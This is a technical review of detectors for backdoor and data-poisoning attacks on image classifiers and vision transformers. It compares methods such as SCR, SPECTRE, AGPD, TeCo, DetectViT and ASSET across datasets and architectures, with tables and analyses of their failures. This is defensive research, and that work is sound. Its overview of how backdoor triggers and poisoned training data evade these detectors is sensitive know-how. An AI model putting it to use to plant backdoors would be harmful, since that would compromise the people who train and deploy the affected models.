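2. Rebuild each suspect image's features h as a weighted average of the reference images with the same label. The weights αⱼ can't be negative, must add up to 1, and minimize ‖h − Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ‖² + λ‖α‖². The second term discourages the method from relying on a single reference image.
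3. Subtract the rebuilt features to get the residual, r = h − Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ.
4. In each class, model the residuals as two groups with bell-shaped distributions: p(r) = (1 − π) · N(r; 0, I) + π · N(r; u, I). One group is centred on zero. The other is centred on a shift u and has a share π of the images.
5. Compare the length of u across classes. Select a class if its shift exceeds the median by more than ten times the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance from the median.
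6. In a selected class, score each image by how far its residual points along the shift, s = r · u/‖u‖, and flag it if the score is above a threshold.

The threshold comes from the reference images. SCR rebuilds each one from the others in its class and scores it in the same way. If the m reference scores have mean s̄ and standard deviation σ̂, the threshold is

s̄ + t · σ̂ · √(1 + 1/m),

where t is the value that a clean image should exceed only 1% of the time. With 30 reference images per class, the threshold is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

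To illustrate the subtraction with invented numbers, suppose a class has two reference images with features (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0), and the trigger affects only the third feature. A clean image at (3, 1, 0) is three quarters of the first reference plus one quarter of the second, so subtracting that combination leaves a residual of zero. Adding the trigger moves the image to (3, 1, 2) and leaves a residual of (0, 0, 2), which is the trigger's effect alone. If the defender subtracted the class average (2, 2, 0) instead, a clean image at (4, 0, 0) would look more suspicious than the poisoned one, because it is 2.8 units from the average and the poisoned image is only 2.4.

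When Yang and colleagues tested this choice, subtracting the class average lowered the average TPR on Tiny ImageNet from 99.8% to 44.4%, and subtracting the nearest reference image lowered it to zero. Scoring images by the size of the residual instead of its direction gave a TPR of 25.5%. A large residual may only mean that the reference images don't include anything similar. A shared direction is better evidence of poisoning, because unusual clean images are less likely to differ in the same way.

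### The averages and the failures behind them

The table gives the average TPR and FPR for each dataset. The last column counts the tests in which a detector found fewer than 80% of the poisoned samples, which Yang and colleagues treat as failure.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 TPR / FPR | CIFAR-100 TPR / FPR | Tiny ImageNet TPR / FPR | Failures in 30 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 99.7% / 2.0% | 99.9% / 0.4% | 99.8% / 0.2% | 0 |
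| Confusion training | 80.3% / 2.8% | 62.0% / 1.3% | 87.0% / 1.2% | 7 |
| SPECTRE | 86.0% / 3.1% | 65.6% / 0.6% | 66.1% / 0.3% | 11 |
| AGPD | 71.2% / 4.1% | 43.3% / 0.2% | 63.9% / 15.8% | 12 |
| PSBD | 74.1% / 19.9% | 54.8% / 2.5% | 53.0% / 4.1% | 12 |
| SCAn | 40.0% / 0.0% | 65.9% / 0.0% | 65.7% / 0.0% | 13 |
| SAM-Beatrix | 83.2% / 5.0% | 68.8% / 5.1% | 77.8% / 5.0% | 14 |
| Beatrix | 81.2% / 3.9% | 37.4% / 3.7% | 53.7% / 10.6% | 16 |
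| FLARE | 41.3% / 10.3% | 52.7% / 1.1% | 33.3% / 0.3% | 17 |

SCR's lowest TPR in any test was 98.2%, against BadNets on CIFAR-10. Every other detector failed at least once on each dataset.

Confusion training had an average TPR of 80% on CIFAR-10, but its results varied widely by attack. It found between 83% and 100% of the poisoned samples in ten attacks and none in the other two, BPP and Adap-Blend. AGPD found none of the samples poisoned by BAAT, COMBAT or LC. Against LC it also flagged about 7,800 clean images. A CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000 images, so in at least some runs AGPD must have selected more than one wrong class.

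SCAn's average of 40% is even less informative, because it counts seven of the twelve CIFAR-10 attacks as zero. SCAn failed to identify the poisoned class in those seven. In the other five, it found 96% of the poisoned samples with almost no false positives. Six of the seven failures were at a poisoning rate of 1%, and the seventh was TaCT at 2%. Yuan and colleagues had already found that SCAn picks the right class less than 20% of the time at a 1% rate.

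A detector can also fail by flagging too many clean images. Against SSBA on CIFAR-10, FLARE flagged about 23,600 clean images but only about 22 of the 2,500 poisoned ones. AGPD found at least 96% of the poisoned images in four of the Tiny ImageNet attacks, which counts as success under the 80% rule, but it flagged more than a third of the clean images on average.

### When poisoned images fill the target class

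At the same poisoning rate, a dirty-label attack poisons a larger share of the target class when the dataset has more classes. At 1%, the attack adds 500 poisoned images to a CIFAR-10 class with about 5,000 clean ones. On Tiny ImageNet, it adds 1,000 to a class with about 500 clean ones, so two thirds of the class is poisoned.

This undermines SPECTRE, which treats the majority as normal. Hayase and colleagues tested it with at most 500 poisoned images alongside 5,000 clean ones. Yang and colleagues gave it the target class and the number of poisoned samples, and their results imply that it flagged exactly that number. Against BadNets on Tiny ImageNet, that meant flagging 1,000 images from a class with only 500 clean ones. At least half of those flags had to be correct, so the TPR of 50.8% means that SPECTRE flagged nearly every clean image in the class.

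A high TPR can be no better than chance. Against FTrojan, with 5,000 poisoned images in the class, SPECTRE's TPR was 90.7%, while choosing 5,000 images at random from that class would give 90.9%.

SPECTRE's average FPR on CIFAR-10 is probably too high because of an error in the published results. The reported FPR against COMBAT is 32.9%, but the target class contained only 2,500 clean images, 5.3% of the total. An FPR of 3.29% would match the number of flags in the other tests. With that correction, the average would fall from 3.1% to 0.6%.

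### How many flagged images are poisoned?

Precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned. For a poisoning rate p, it is

precision = p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR).

At a 1% poisoning rate, 50,000 CIFAR-10 images include 500 poisoned ones. SCR's average TPR of 99.71% means it finds about 499 of them, and its average FPR of 1.96% means it also flags about 970 of the 49,500 clean images. About 34% of the 1,469 flagged images are therefore poisoned, which is the detector's precision. With the same TPR and FPR, precision would be 73% at a 5% poisoning rate and 5% at 0.1%.

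Precision varies by attack. Against BPP at a 1% rate, SCR flagged about 280 clean images, for a precision of 64%. Against Adap-Blend at the same rate, it flagged about 1,770, and precision fell to 22%. Based on its average results on CIFAR-10, PSBD would flag about 9,900 clean images and 370 poisoned ones.

SCR's false positives are also concentrated, because it flags images only in the classes it selects. If it selected only the target class, the 970 clean images it flags would be about a fifth of the clean images in that class. The share would be about 43% on CIFAR-100 and 46% on Tiny ImageNet. The FPRs are lower on those datasets because each class is a smaller part of the dataset, not because SCR separates the two groups better there.

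These shares are far above the 1% that the threshold should allow. Yang and colleagues suggest this happens because SCR fits the direction of the shift to the suspect images, so it can pick up accidental patterns that raise their scores but not those of the reference images. When the researchers skipped class selection and scored every class, the average FPR rose to between 47% and 63%.

The low overall FPR thus depends on choosing the right classes. On the unpoisoned versions of all three datasets, SCR correctly selected no class and removed nothing, though three datasets are a small sample. A defender who screens mostly clean data would benefit more from avoiding false positives than from another percentage point of TPR.

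### Does losing the clean images matter?

Yang and colleagues removed the flagged images and trained new networks from scratch. They compared the results with those from three control datasets: one with exactly the poisoned images removed, one with equal numbers of random images removed, and the original clean dataset.

| Dataset | Training data | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy in the target class | ASR |
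|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Filtered by SCR | 94.6% | 93.0% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Exactly the poisoned images removed | 94.9% | 95.3% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random images removed | 94.6% | 92.6% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Original clean dataset | 95.0% | 92.8% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Filtered by SCR | 74.8% | 86.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Exactly the poisoned images removed | 74.6% | 89.9% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Random images removed | 74.3% | 74.8% | 66.5% |
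| CIFAR-100 | Original clean dataset | 74.5% | 87.0% | – |
| Tiny ImageNet | Filtered by SCR | 63.1% | 85.8% | 0.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Exactly the poisoned images removed | 63.0% | 88.2% | 1.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Random images removed | 62.9% | 67.6% | 59.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Original clean dataset | 63.0% | 82.0% | – |

Filtering with SCR removed the backdoor and hardly changed overall accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 0.3 percentage points lower than with perfect filtering. SCR discarded 970 clean images out of 49,500, a small loss for the dataset as a whole.

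The loss of accuracy was larger in the target class, between 2.3 and 3.6 points compared with perfect filtering. These figures are less certain because, on all three datasets, perfect filtering gave higher accuracy in the target class than the original clean data, for no obvious reason. A Tiny ImageNet class has only 50 test images, so one image changes its accuracy by two points.

The ASR was lower after filtering than after removing all the poisoned images and nothing else. Even a network without a backdoor sometimes misclassifies a triggered image as the target class. SCR also removes clean images of that class, which may make the network less likely to predict it.

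The loss could matter more to a defender whose target class is rare or unusually important. A hospital that collected 500 images of a rare disease could not easily replace 200 of them. But the defender doesn't have to delete flagged images. A person could inspect all of the flagged images, about 1,470 out of 50,000, although invisible triggers and clean labels would make the poisoned ones harder to spot.

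### Did the comparison treat the other detectors fairly?

Yang and colleagues ran every detector themselves and had an interest in the outcome. One check is to compare their figures with those from other teams. Yuan and colleagues tested AGPD, SCAn and Beatrix, and Li and colleagues, who designed PSBD, tested SCAn and SPECTRE. Both teams poisoned 10% of the dataset in most of their tests. Average TPRs and FPRs on CIFAR-10 were:

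| Detector | Yang and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGPD | 71.2% / 4.1% | 96.7% / 0.2% | – |
| PSBD | 74.1% / 19.9% | – | 99.4% / 13.6% |
| SCAn | 40.0% / 0.0% | 72.8% / 0.6% | 83.2% / 1.3% |
| Beatrix | 81.2% / 3.9% | 23.9% / 8.6% | – |
| SPECTRE | 86.0% / 3.1% | – | 92.3% / 40.6% |

AGPD and PSBD do much worse here than in their original tests, but on CIFAR-10 most of the gap comes from clean-label attacks. Yang and colleagues measured an average TPR of 94% for AGPD and 97% for PSBD against the eight attacks that change labels, which is close to the original claims. Against the four clean-label attacks, the averages were 25% and 28%. The original tests included few clean-label attacks and used more poisoned samples. Yuan and colleagues tested AGPD on two clean-label attacks, with half of the target class poisoned, and it found nearly all the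 poisoned samples in both.

Beatrix did far better in Yang and colleagues' tests than in Yuan and colleagues', with a TPR against SIG of 99.4% compared with zero. One possible reason is that Yang and colleagues supplied 30 clean images per class, while Yuan and colleagues supplied ten. Whatever the reason, Yang and colleagues didn't weaken every competing detector.

SPECTRE's results depend heavily on what the tester supplies. In Li and colleagues' tests at a 10% poisoning rate, it flagged half of the dataset. At the 1% rate they used for Adap-Blend, it flagged 15%, as expected if it removes 1.5 times the number of poisoned samples from each of the ten classes. Yang and colleagues avoided most of those false positives by giving SPECTRE the target class. Hayase and colleagues have a procedure for finding that class, and it was right in all their tests of attacks with a success rate above 33%.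 Yang and colleagues' figures therefore show how SPECTRE can perform when the target class is identified correctly and the defender also knows the exact number of poisoned samples.

On Tiny ImageNet, the results for AGPD conflict more sharply. Yuan and colleagues reported TPRs of at least 99.8% for all eight attacks, including Blended and SSBA. Yang and colleagues measured zero for both of those at a 1% rate. A third team, Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani (2025), in *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks*, supports the view that AGPD can fail there. They poisoned 10% of the data, used AGPD's default settings and repeated each test five times. They report F1 scores, which combine precision and TPR:

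F1 = 2 · precision · TPR / (precision + TPR).

With a small white square as the trigger, AGPD's average F1 on Tiny ImageNet was 59%, with a standard deviation of 54 points. Three runs at 98.7% and two at zero would produce those numbers. With a trigger that covered the whole image, its average F1 on CIFAR-10 was 79% with a standard deviation of 44 points, which fits four runs at 99.2% and one at zero. AGPD seems to find almost all the poisoned samples when it selects the right class and none when it doesn't. Yang and colleagues say that their results varied little between runs and leave out the variance, so readers can't tell from their averages whether a detector sometimes fails this way. Aseervatham and colleagues were also promoting a competing detector, but they used the same architecture and number of clean images as Yuan and colleagues.

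The number of clean images may have favoured SCR. Yang and colleagues tested SCR with three to 50 clean images per class, found that its TPR mostly stopped improving at around 30, and gave that number to every method that uses clean images. That makes 300 images for CIFAR-10. In the original papers' main tests, confusion training had 2,000 and PSBD had 2,500. Tang and colleagues used between 1% and 10% of the size of the training set for SCAn, which would be 500 to 5,000. The smaller number probably doesn't explain why confusion training failed completely against two attacks on CIFAR-10, because its lowest TPR with 250 clean images was 84% in the original paper. Giving each method the same number is also reasonable, because a defender who has only 300 clean images needs to know how the detectors compare with 300.

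### Attacks with more than one target

All the attacks in the comparison had a single target class, which suits SCR because it selects classes whose shift is much larger than the median. If an attacker poisoned most classes, the median would rise and perhaps no class would stand out. Yang and colleagues list attacks with several targets as future work.

SCAn also selects classes by comparing them with one another, and its results suggest that this can fail when many classes are poisoned. When Aseervatham and colleagues used BadNets to poison all the classes, SCAn's F1 was zero on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, compared with averages of 99.6% and 97.4% with one target class. Yuan and colleagues used only five target classes out of ten, and SCAn still found nothing in any of five tests.

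AGPD found an average of 97.4% of the poisoned samples in those five tests. If no class stands out, it can instead use a fixed limit on the spread of the gradients, which doesn't depend on the other classes. But it averaged an F1 of only 34% in Aseervatham and colleagues' tests when all the classes of Tiny ImageNet were poisoned. There is thus no good evidence that SCR works against attacks with several targets, and the evidence for AGPD is mixed.

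### What such tests leave out

Abad and colleagues found that researchers had tested more than 73% of the defences in their review on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Only about 20% had been tested on ImageNet-1K, the standard 1,000-class version of ImageNet. Most tests used simple, visible patches as triggers, and almost none included an attacker who knew the defence. When Abad and colleagues ran some of the defences on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks, performance dropped substantially, contradicting published claims.

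Yang and colleagues avoid some of these faults by including clean-label attacks, invisible triggers and unpoisoned datasets. But their images are only 32 or 64 pixels across, and their largest dataset has 100,000 images. SCR needs 30 trusted images for each class, which would mean 30,000 for ImageNet-1K. A company that trains on millions of photographs from the web might also not have the kind of classes SCR compares.

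Abad and colleagues also found that authors almost never report running time or memory use, though either can make a detector unusable. Li and colleagues couldn't finish running SCAn on GTSRB or Tiny ImageNet within their time limit, although Yang and colleagues got results for it on Tiny ImageNet. Yuan and colleagues warn that AGPD may need a lot of computation for large models because it examines every layer.

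All nine detectors require a network trained on the suspect data. Their other requirements differ:

| Detector | Clean images | What else the detector needs or assumes |
|---|---|---|
| SCR | 30 per class, with labels | Target classes that stand out from the rest |
| AGPD | At least one per class; ten in its authors' tests | Gradients at every layer |
| SCAn | 1% to 10% of the size of the training set | The same kind of variation in every class |
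| Beatrix | Some from each class | Gram matrices of the network's features |
| SAM-Beatrix | Some from each class | Sharpness-aware training |
| PSBD | 5% of the size of the training set, without labels | Repeated runs with dropout |
| Confusion training | 2,000 in its authors' main CIFAR-10 tests | Further training on deliberately wrong labels |
| SPECTRE | None | An estimate of the number of poisoned samples, and a minority of them in the target class |
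| FLARE | None | Features from several layers |

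## Do detectors work across image-model architectures and ways of training?

A detector that works well on one network can fail on another, and TeCo is the clearest example. TeCo corrupts the image, while DDP prunes the network, and both check inputs to a finished model. Guan and colleagues let each detector pick the suspect inputs that guide a repair of the model, then measured the average attack success rate (ASR):

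| Network and dataset | Attacks | ASR before repair | Repair guided by TeCo | Repair guided by DDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 7 | 88.18% | 1.55% | 2.32% |
| PreAct-ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 6 | 99.01% | 2.12% | 2.11% |
| PreAct-ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 5 | 91.51% | 13.86% | 1.88% |
| DenseNet161, CIFAR-10 | 5 | 88.28% | 30.98% | 3.53% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 7 | 85.40% | 65.59% | 2.64% |

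With PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18, the two detectors worked equally well on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. With VGG19, only DDP led to a successful repair.

These figures measure repair, so they are indirect evidence about detection. The one direct measurement is TeCo's AUC of about 0.5 on VGG, which is no better than guessing. The repair results are consistent with this. When Guan and colleagues used randomly chosen inputs to guide the repair of the ResNet, the average ASR was 65.2%, almost the same as when TeCo guided the repair of VGG19.

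### Why did TeCo fail on VGG?

The results vary widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. On VGG19, repair guided by TeCo barely changed the ASR of BadNets, Blended, SIG, SSBA and LF (which hides its trigger in an image's low frequencies). But it cut the ASR of WaNet from 86% to 1% and that of IAB from 72% to 20%. Repair using random inputs had left WaNet's ASR at 79% on the ResNet, so TeCo probably found the warped images on VGG19. Its AUC is therefore unlikely to be 0.5 for every attack.

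TeCo also struggled with one attack, SIG, on a ResNet. On CIFAR-100, SIG still had an ASR of 63% after repair, while the other four attacks were each below 2%. On DenseNet161, SIG kept an ASR of 99% and Blended fell to 2%. TeCo's success seems to depend on the combination of network, attack and dataset.

Guan and colleagues attribute the failure to TeCo's sensitivity to architecture but don't explain the cause. The lack of batch normalization in their VGG19 may contribute but can't fully explain it, because TeCo also failed against SIG on their DenseNet161, which has batch normalization. The poisoning rate may also contribute, because they had to poison 10% of the training set to plant LF and SSBA in VGG19, compared with 1% for the ResNet. But it can't fully explain the failure either, because they poisoned 1% for BadNets, Blended and SIG on both networks.

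A third possibility is that VGG19 violates TeCo's assumption that predictions on clean images change at similar severities for every type of corruption. If VGG19 were robust to blur but not to noise, these severities would vary for clean images too, and their scores would overlap with those of poisoned images. Comparing the severities for clean images on the two networks would test this, but Guan and colleagues do not report that comparison.

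### More stable results on convolutional networks

Yang and colleagues repeated their tests of SCR, which inspects training data, on three more convolutional networks, including MobileNetV3, a small design for phones. The table gives the average TPR and FPR:

| Dataset | ResNet-18 | PreAct-ResNet18 | VGG-16 | MobileNetV3-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.7% / 2.0% | 99.5% / 1.7% | 99.1% / 1.5% | 98.9% / 1.0% |
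| CIFAR-100 | 99.9% / 0.4% | 99.3% / 0.4% | 99.4% / 0.5% | 99.0% / 0.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.8% / 0.2% | 99.6% / 0.2% | 99.4% / 0.3% | 99.5% / 0.3% |

Averages this high are unlikely to hide a failure on a single attack. For example, a TPR that averages 98.94% over twelve attacks can't be below 87% for any of them. However, Yang and colleagues chose a suitable layer to read in each network, and a defender with a new architecture would have to choose one too. They also don't report how the eight competing detectors perform on these extra networks, so it is unclear whether SCR is unusually stable across architectures.

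*Training with More Confidence* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) describes a training method called NONE, based on the paper's finding that neurons carrying a backdoor tend to stay active and so behave like linear functions. During training, NONE finds these neurons, removes the samples that activate them unusually, resets the neurons and continues training.

On CIFAR-10, NONE found at least 99.2% of the poisoned samples in each of six tests, which combined two attacks with three networks: VGG16, ResNet18 and Network in Network (NiN), an early convolutional design. At least 98.8% of the samples it flagged were poisoned.

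The same work shows that another training method, ABL, depends strongly on architecture. ABL isolates the samples that a network learns fastest. Against BadNets on traffic signs, it left an ASR of 0.9% on ResNet18 but 95.8% on VGG16 and 99.5% on NiN, while NONE left less than 1% on all three. Wang and colleagues suggest that NiN and VGG can't learn the trigger quickly enough for ABL to detect it. ABL's performance also depends on the attack, as it left an ASR of 94% on ResNet18 when each class of traffic sign had its own target class.

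NONE has a different weakness, in that it fails against large triggers. On CIFAR-10's 32-by-32-pixel images, it left an ASR of 1% with a 3-by-3 trigger, 32% with a 15-by-15 trigger, and almost 100% with a 20-by-20 trigger. Wang and colleagues consider such large triggers too obvious to be practical. That is reasonable for a solid patch, but a blended trigger can cover a whole image and remain faint.

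### Dropping and shuffling patches in vision transformers

Because a vision transformer processes an image as a set of patches, a defender can remove or rearrange the patches and see whether the prediction changes. *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (Doan, Lao and colleagues, 2022) uses both operations. Dropping patches at random may remove part of a small trigger, so the prediction should change more often for a poisoned image than for a clean one. Shuffling the patches breaks up the object but leaves traces of a trigger that covers the whole image, so with this kind of trigger the prediction should change less often for a poisoned image than for a clean one.

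The detector repeats each operation T times and counts the changes:

F_d(x) = Σₜ 1[f(dropₜ(x)) ≠ f(x)] and F_s(x) = Σₜ 1[f(shuffleₜ(x)) ≠ f(x)].

It flags x if F_d is above one threshold or F_s is below another. The defender sets these thresholds at the 90th percentile of F_d and the 10th percentile of F_s on a set of clean images.

Doan and colleagues tested detection across architectures on inputs to trained models. They used two vision transformers, ViT and DeiT, and three convolutional networks, including a large one called BiT. All five started from pretrained weights. The attacks were BadNets and ReFool, whose trigger looks like a reflection in a window. The table gives the TPR and the true negative rate (TNR), the share of clean inputs that the detector passes, or 100% minus the FPR.

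| Attack and dataset | ViT | DeiT | VGG11 | ResNet18 | BiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 90.1% / 99.5% | 91.9% / 96.2% | 88.1% / 62.9% | 88.8% / 89.3% | 90.0% / 87.7% |
| BadNets, GTSRB | 94.9% / 98.8% | 93.6% / 97.7% | 20.2% / 80.7% | 93.8% / 90.0% | 93.9% / 92.9% |
| BadNets, Tiny ImageNet | 95.8% / 64.8% | 95.8% / 64.7% | 81.3% / 20.5% | 99.0% / 56.5% | 98.6% / 42.6% |
| ReFool, CIFAR-10 | 90.0% / 83.2% | 66.8% / 81.5% | 18.0% / 82.8% | 48.9% / 89.3% | 79.1% / 66.9% |
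| ReFool, GTSRB | 84.1% / 95.6% | 83.6% / 93.6% | 80.0% / 98.5% | 80.2% / 96.6% | 83.3% / 92.1% |
| ReFool, Tiny ImageNet | 90.9% / 87.7% | 85.3% / 85.0% | 69.9% / 97.1% | 12.0% / 96.0% | 5.1% / 98.9% |

The detector worked best on ViT overall. Against BadNets, this was mostly because it raised fewer false alarms than on ResNet18 and BiT, while against ReFool on Tiny ImageNet, it was mostly because it found more of the poisoned inputs. The architecture made little difference against ReFool on GTSRB.

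Doan and colleagues report that the detector wrongly flagged less than 3% of clean inputs on the transformers for BadNets, but the table shows 35% for both transformers on Tiny ImageNet. The two thresholds together should flag at most about 20% of clean inputs, since each is meant to flag no more than about 10%. Either the clean images used to set the thresholds didn't resemble the test images, or the tests used different thresholds.

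In a separate experiment on training data, they trained each network for 50 epochs on a dataset with a patch trigger, removed the samples that the detector flagged, and retrained the same kind of network. This brought the attack success rate close to chance for ViT, DeiT, ResNet18 and BiT, except for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, where it was 16%. But filtering reduced accuracy more for the convolutional networks than for the transformers. On Tiny ImageNet, the relative change in clean accuracy was -1% for ViT and +1% for DeiT, compared with -6% for ResNet18 and -11% for BiT.

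### Do older detectors carry over to transformers?

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) say in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* that defences which work well on convolutional networks perform much worse on vision transformers. They base this on the public benchmark BackdoorBench. This claim covers backdoor defences in general, many of which repair models, so it doesn't show how well detectors pick out poisoned samples.

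The evidence on TeCo conflicts. Liu and colleagues, who designed it, found an average accuracy of about 90% on convolutional networks and 86% to 90% on transformers. In *DetectViT* (November 2026), Huang, Li and colleagues measured AUCs of only 0.63 and 0.51 on two DeiT models, but 0.89 on CLIP, which links images with text.

The choice of attacks may explain the gap. Huang and colleagues used transformer-specific attacks in which the attacker tampers with a pretrained model. Their results are a warning for users of downloaded models, but weaker evidence about ordinary data poisoning.

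Their own detector reads the attention heads, each of which gives every patch a weight. On a clean image, different heads usually look at different places. An obvious patch trigger draws them all to the same spot, while a faint blended trigger makes some heads focus narrowly and others spread their attention widely. DetectViT has a score for each pattern:

S_cons = max over layers of the average of cos(a_h, a_h′) over all pairs of heads,

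S_var = max over layers of Var_h(H_h), with H_h = −Σᵢ a_h,i · log a_h,i.

Here a_h is the list of weights that head h gives to the patches, and H_h is the entropy of those weights, which is higher when the head spreads its attention more evenly. In an image with four patches, a head that puts all its weight on one patch has an entropy of 0, and a head that attends equally to all four has an entropy of log 4, or about 1.39. The variance across heads is 0.48 if half of them are of each kind, and 0 if they are all of the same kind.

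DetectViT flags an input if either score is more than three standard deviations above its average on 64 to 128 clean images, which may come from an unrelated dataset. In the test on CLIP, it had a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0.17%. TeCo had a TPR of 99.2% but an FPR of 39.5%. If 5% of the inputs were poisoned, about 97% of the inputs DetectViT flagged would be poisoned, compared with 12% for TeCo.

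DetectViT can't be used on networks without attention heads. Only one of the four attacks used to test it had a blended trigger, which is weak evidence for the second score, since Karayalçin and colleagues say that earlier attention-based defences work well only against patches.

Karayalçin and colleagues also looked for the backdoor inside ViT models. For each model, they took pairs of clean and triggered images and averaged the difference in activations at a given layer:

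r = average of (activation with trigger − activation without it).

They then scaled r to length 1 and removed that direction from the network's weight matrices, using W_new = W − r·rᵀ·W. Across 33 models, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The method requires knowing the trigger, so it is a way to study backdoors rather than a detector.

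The result still matters for detectors because pruning guided by single neurons, as in DDP, might miss the backdoor or damage much else in the model. A direction can involve many neurons at once, and Karayalçin and colleagues note that features in a transformer needn't line up with individual neurons. Guan and colleagues didn't test DDP on a transformer.

The choice of layer also matters, because a detector would find little if it read, at too early a layer, the token that the model uses for its final prediction. With SSBA, information about the trigger first appeared in that token around the fifth or sixth of twelve layers. With other attacks, it first appeared at different layers.

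### Detection in data without labels

In self-supervised learning, a network first learns general features from unlabelled images. One method, SimCLR, teaches it to give similar features to two altered versions of the same picture. The developer then trains a final layer on a smaller labelled dataset. An attacker can poison the unlabelled images, and without labels the defender can't look for outliers within each class.

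Pan and colleagues adapted five older detectors to this setting and compared them with ASSET. They left out confusion training and STRIP because both depend on labels. The comparison used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and covered three attacks. Two poison half of the images in one class, using a checkerboard and a coloured square as triggers. The third, CTRL, hides its trigger in the image's frequencies and poisons 1% of the dataset.

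| Detector | Checkerboard TPR | Coloured square TPR | CTRL TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| SPECTRE | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Activation Clustering | 6.7% | 9.9% | 36.8% |
| ABL | 5.8% | 6.2% | 20.2% |
| Beatrix | 0.9% | 2.8% | 73.4% |
| ASSET | 91.5% | 96.0% | 97.4% |

All the older detectors had an average TPR below 26%. This average understates how well Beatrix detects a working backdoor, because the checkerboard and coloured-square attacks had very low success rates and left little backdoor behaviour in the network for most detectors to find. CTRL had an ASR of 81%, and Beatrix found nearly three quarters of its poisoned images. Filtering with Beatrix lowered CTRL's ASR to 17%, while filtering with ASSET lowered it to 2.5%.

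The older detectors were also at a disadvantage. Beatrix and Activation Clustering normally examine one class at a time, but Pan and colleagues had no labels, so they had to process all the images together.

ASSET's TPR stayed above 91% on CIFAR-10 with four self-supervised methods. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet with the vision transformer ViT-Small, its TPR ranged from 88.6% to 98.8%, and its FPR never exceeded 0.34%. Pan and colleagues don't report the older detectors' results on that dataset. They also tested whether ASSET needs to know the number of classes in the final task. Its TPR against CTRL was at least 92.6% when the detection network had between 5 and 1,000 outputs.

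### Detection when a pretrained model is fine-tuned

In transfer learning, a developer starts with a pretrained network and fine-tunes either all its layers or only the last one on labelled data. Pan and colleagues tested detectors on poisoned fine-tuning data. They also tested two of their CIFAR-10 attacks on networks trained from scratch, with the same 20% poisoning rate, so the results can be compared directly. The table gives TPRs. The TPRs for training from scratch are calculated from the number of poisoned images each detector missed.

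| Detector | BadNets, from scratch | BadNets, all layers fine-tuned | Blended, from scratch | Blended, last layer fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 91.8% | 82.3% | 97.7% | 11.6% |
| SPECTRE | 98.3% | 85.1% | 99.7% | 68.5% |
| Beatrix | 98.9% | 64.4% | 99.7% | 13.1% |
| Activation Clustering | 89.1% | 21.6% | 96.9% | 0.6% |
| ABL | 54.1% | 59.8% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
| STRIP | 96.7% | 92.3% | 83.3% | 67.1% |
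| Confusion training | 99.8% | 94.6% | 63.4% | 0.0% |
| ASSET | 99.9% | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

Three of the four feature-based detectors in the top rows almost completely failed against the Blended attack when only the last layer was fine-tuned. Pan and colleagues explain that a pretrained network already has good features for ordinary images, so poisoned and clean images overlap more than they do after training from scratch. When only the last layer changes, the network can't learn new features for the trigger. The fine-tuning set was also much smaller, which may explain part of the drop.

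Pan and colleagues ran a similar test with a pretrained ViT-Tiny on STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes. It is the broadest of these comparisons of training-data detectors on a vision transformer. Averaged over four attacks, ASSET had a TPR of 96.8% and an FPR of 0.3%, and confusion training had a TPR of 94.0% and an FPR of 5.9%. The TPR was 76.9% for Beatrix, 72.3% for ABL, 39.1% for SPECTRE and 27.0% for Spectral Signatures. This test also differs from those on ResNets trained from scratch in its dataset and training method, so the architecture may not be responsible for the lower scores.

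A high TPR didn't always mean the backdoor was gone. Confusion training found 98.7% of the Blended images in STL-10, but the model trained on the remaining data still had an ASR of 90%.

### Using one network for detection and another for the final model

The table below collects the results by architecture. The measures differ between rows, so results can be compared only within a row. "Untested" means that neither the detector's own paper nor the comparisons above give a result.

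| Detector | What it inspects | ResNet | VGG | DenseNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDP | Inputs | ASR after repair 2.3% | 2.6% | 3.5% | Untested |
| TeCo | Inputs | ASR after repair 1.6% | 65.6% | 31.0% | AUC from 0.51 to 0.89 |
| Patch processing (BadNets, CIFAR-10) | Inputs | TPR 89%, FPR 11% | TPR 88%, FPR 37% | Untested | TPR 90%, FPR 0.5% |
| SCR (CIFAR-10) | Training data | TPR 99.7% | TPR 99.1% | Untested | Untested |
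| NONE (BadNets, CIFAR-10) | Training data | TPR 99.9% | TPR 100% | Untested | Untested |
| ABL (BadNets, GTSRB) | Training data | ASR 0.9% | ASR 95.8% | Untested | TPR 72% in fine-tuning |
| Confusion training | Training data | TPR 80% to 84% on CIFAR-10 | Less stable | Less stable | TPR 94% in fine-tuning |
| ASSET | Training data | TPR 96% on CIFAR-10 | Only against adaptive attacks | Untested | TPR 97% in fine-tuning |

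The gaps matter most to a defender who checks inputs to a finished model, because that defender can't change the architecture. A defender who cleans training data can run the detector on a different architecture from the one they plan to train, because the list of suspect images is useful for either. For example, someone who wants to train a vision transformer could run SCR with a ResNet-18, remove the flagged images and train the transformer on the rest.

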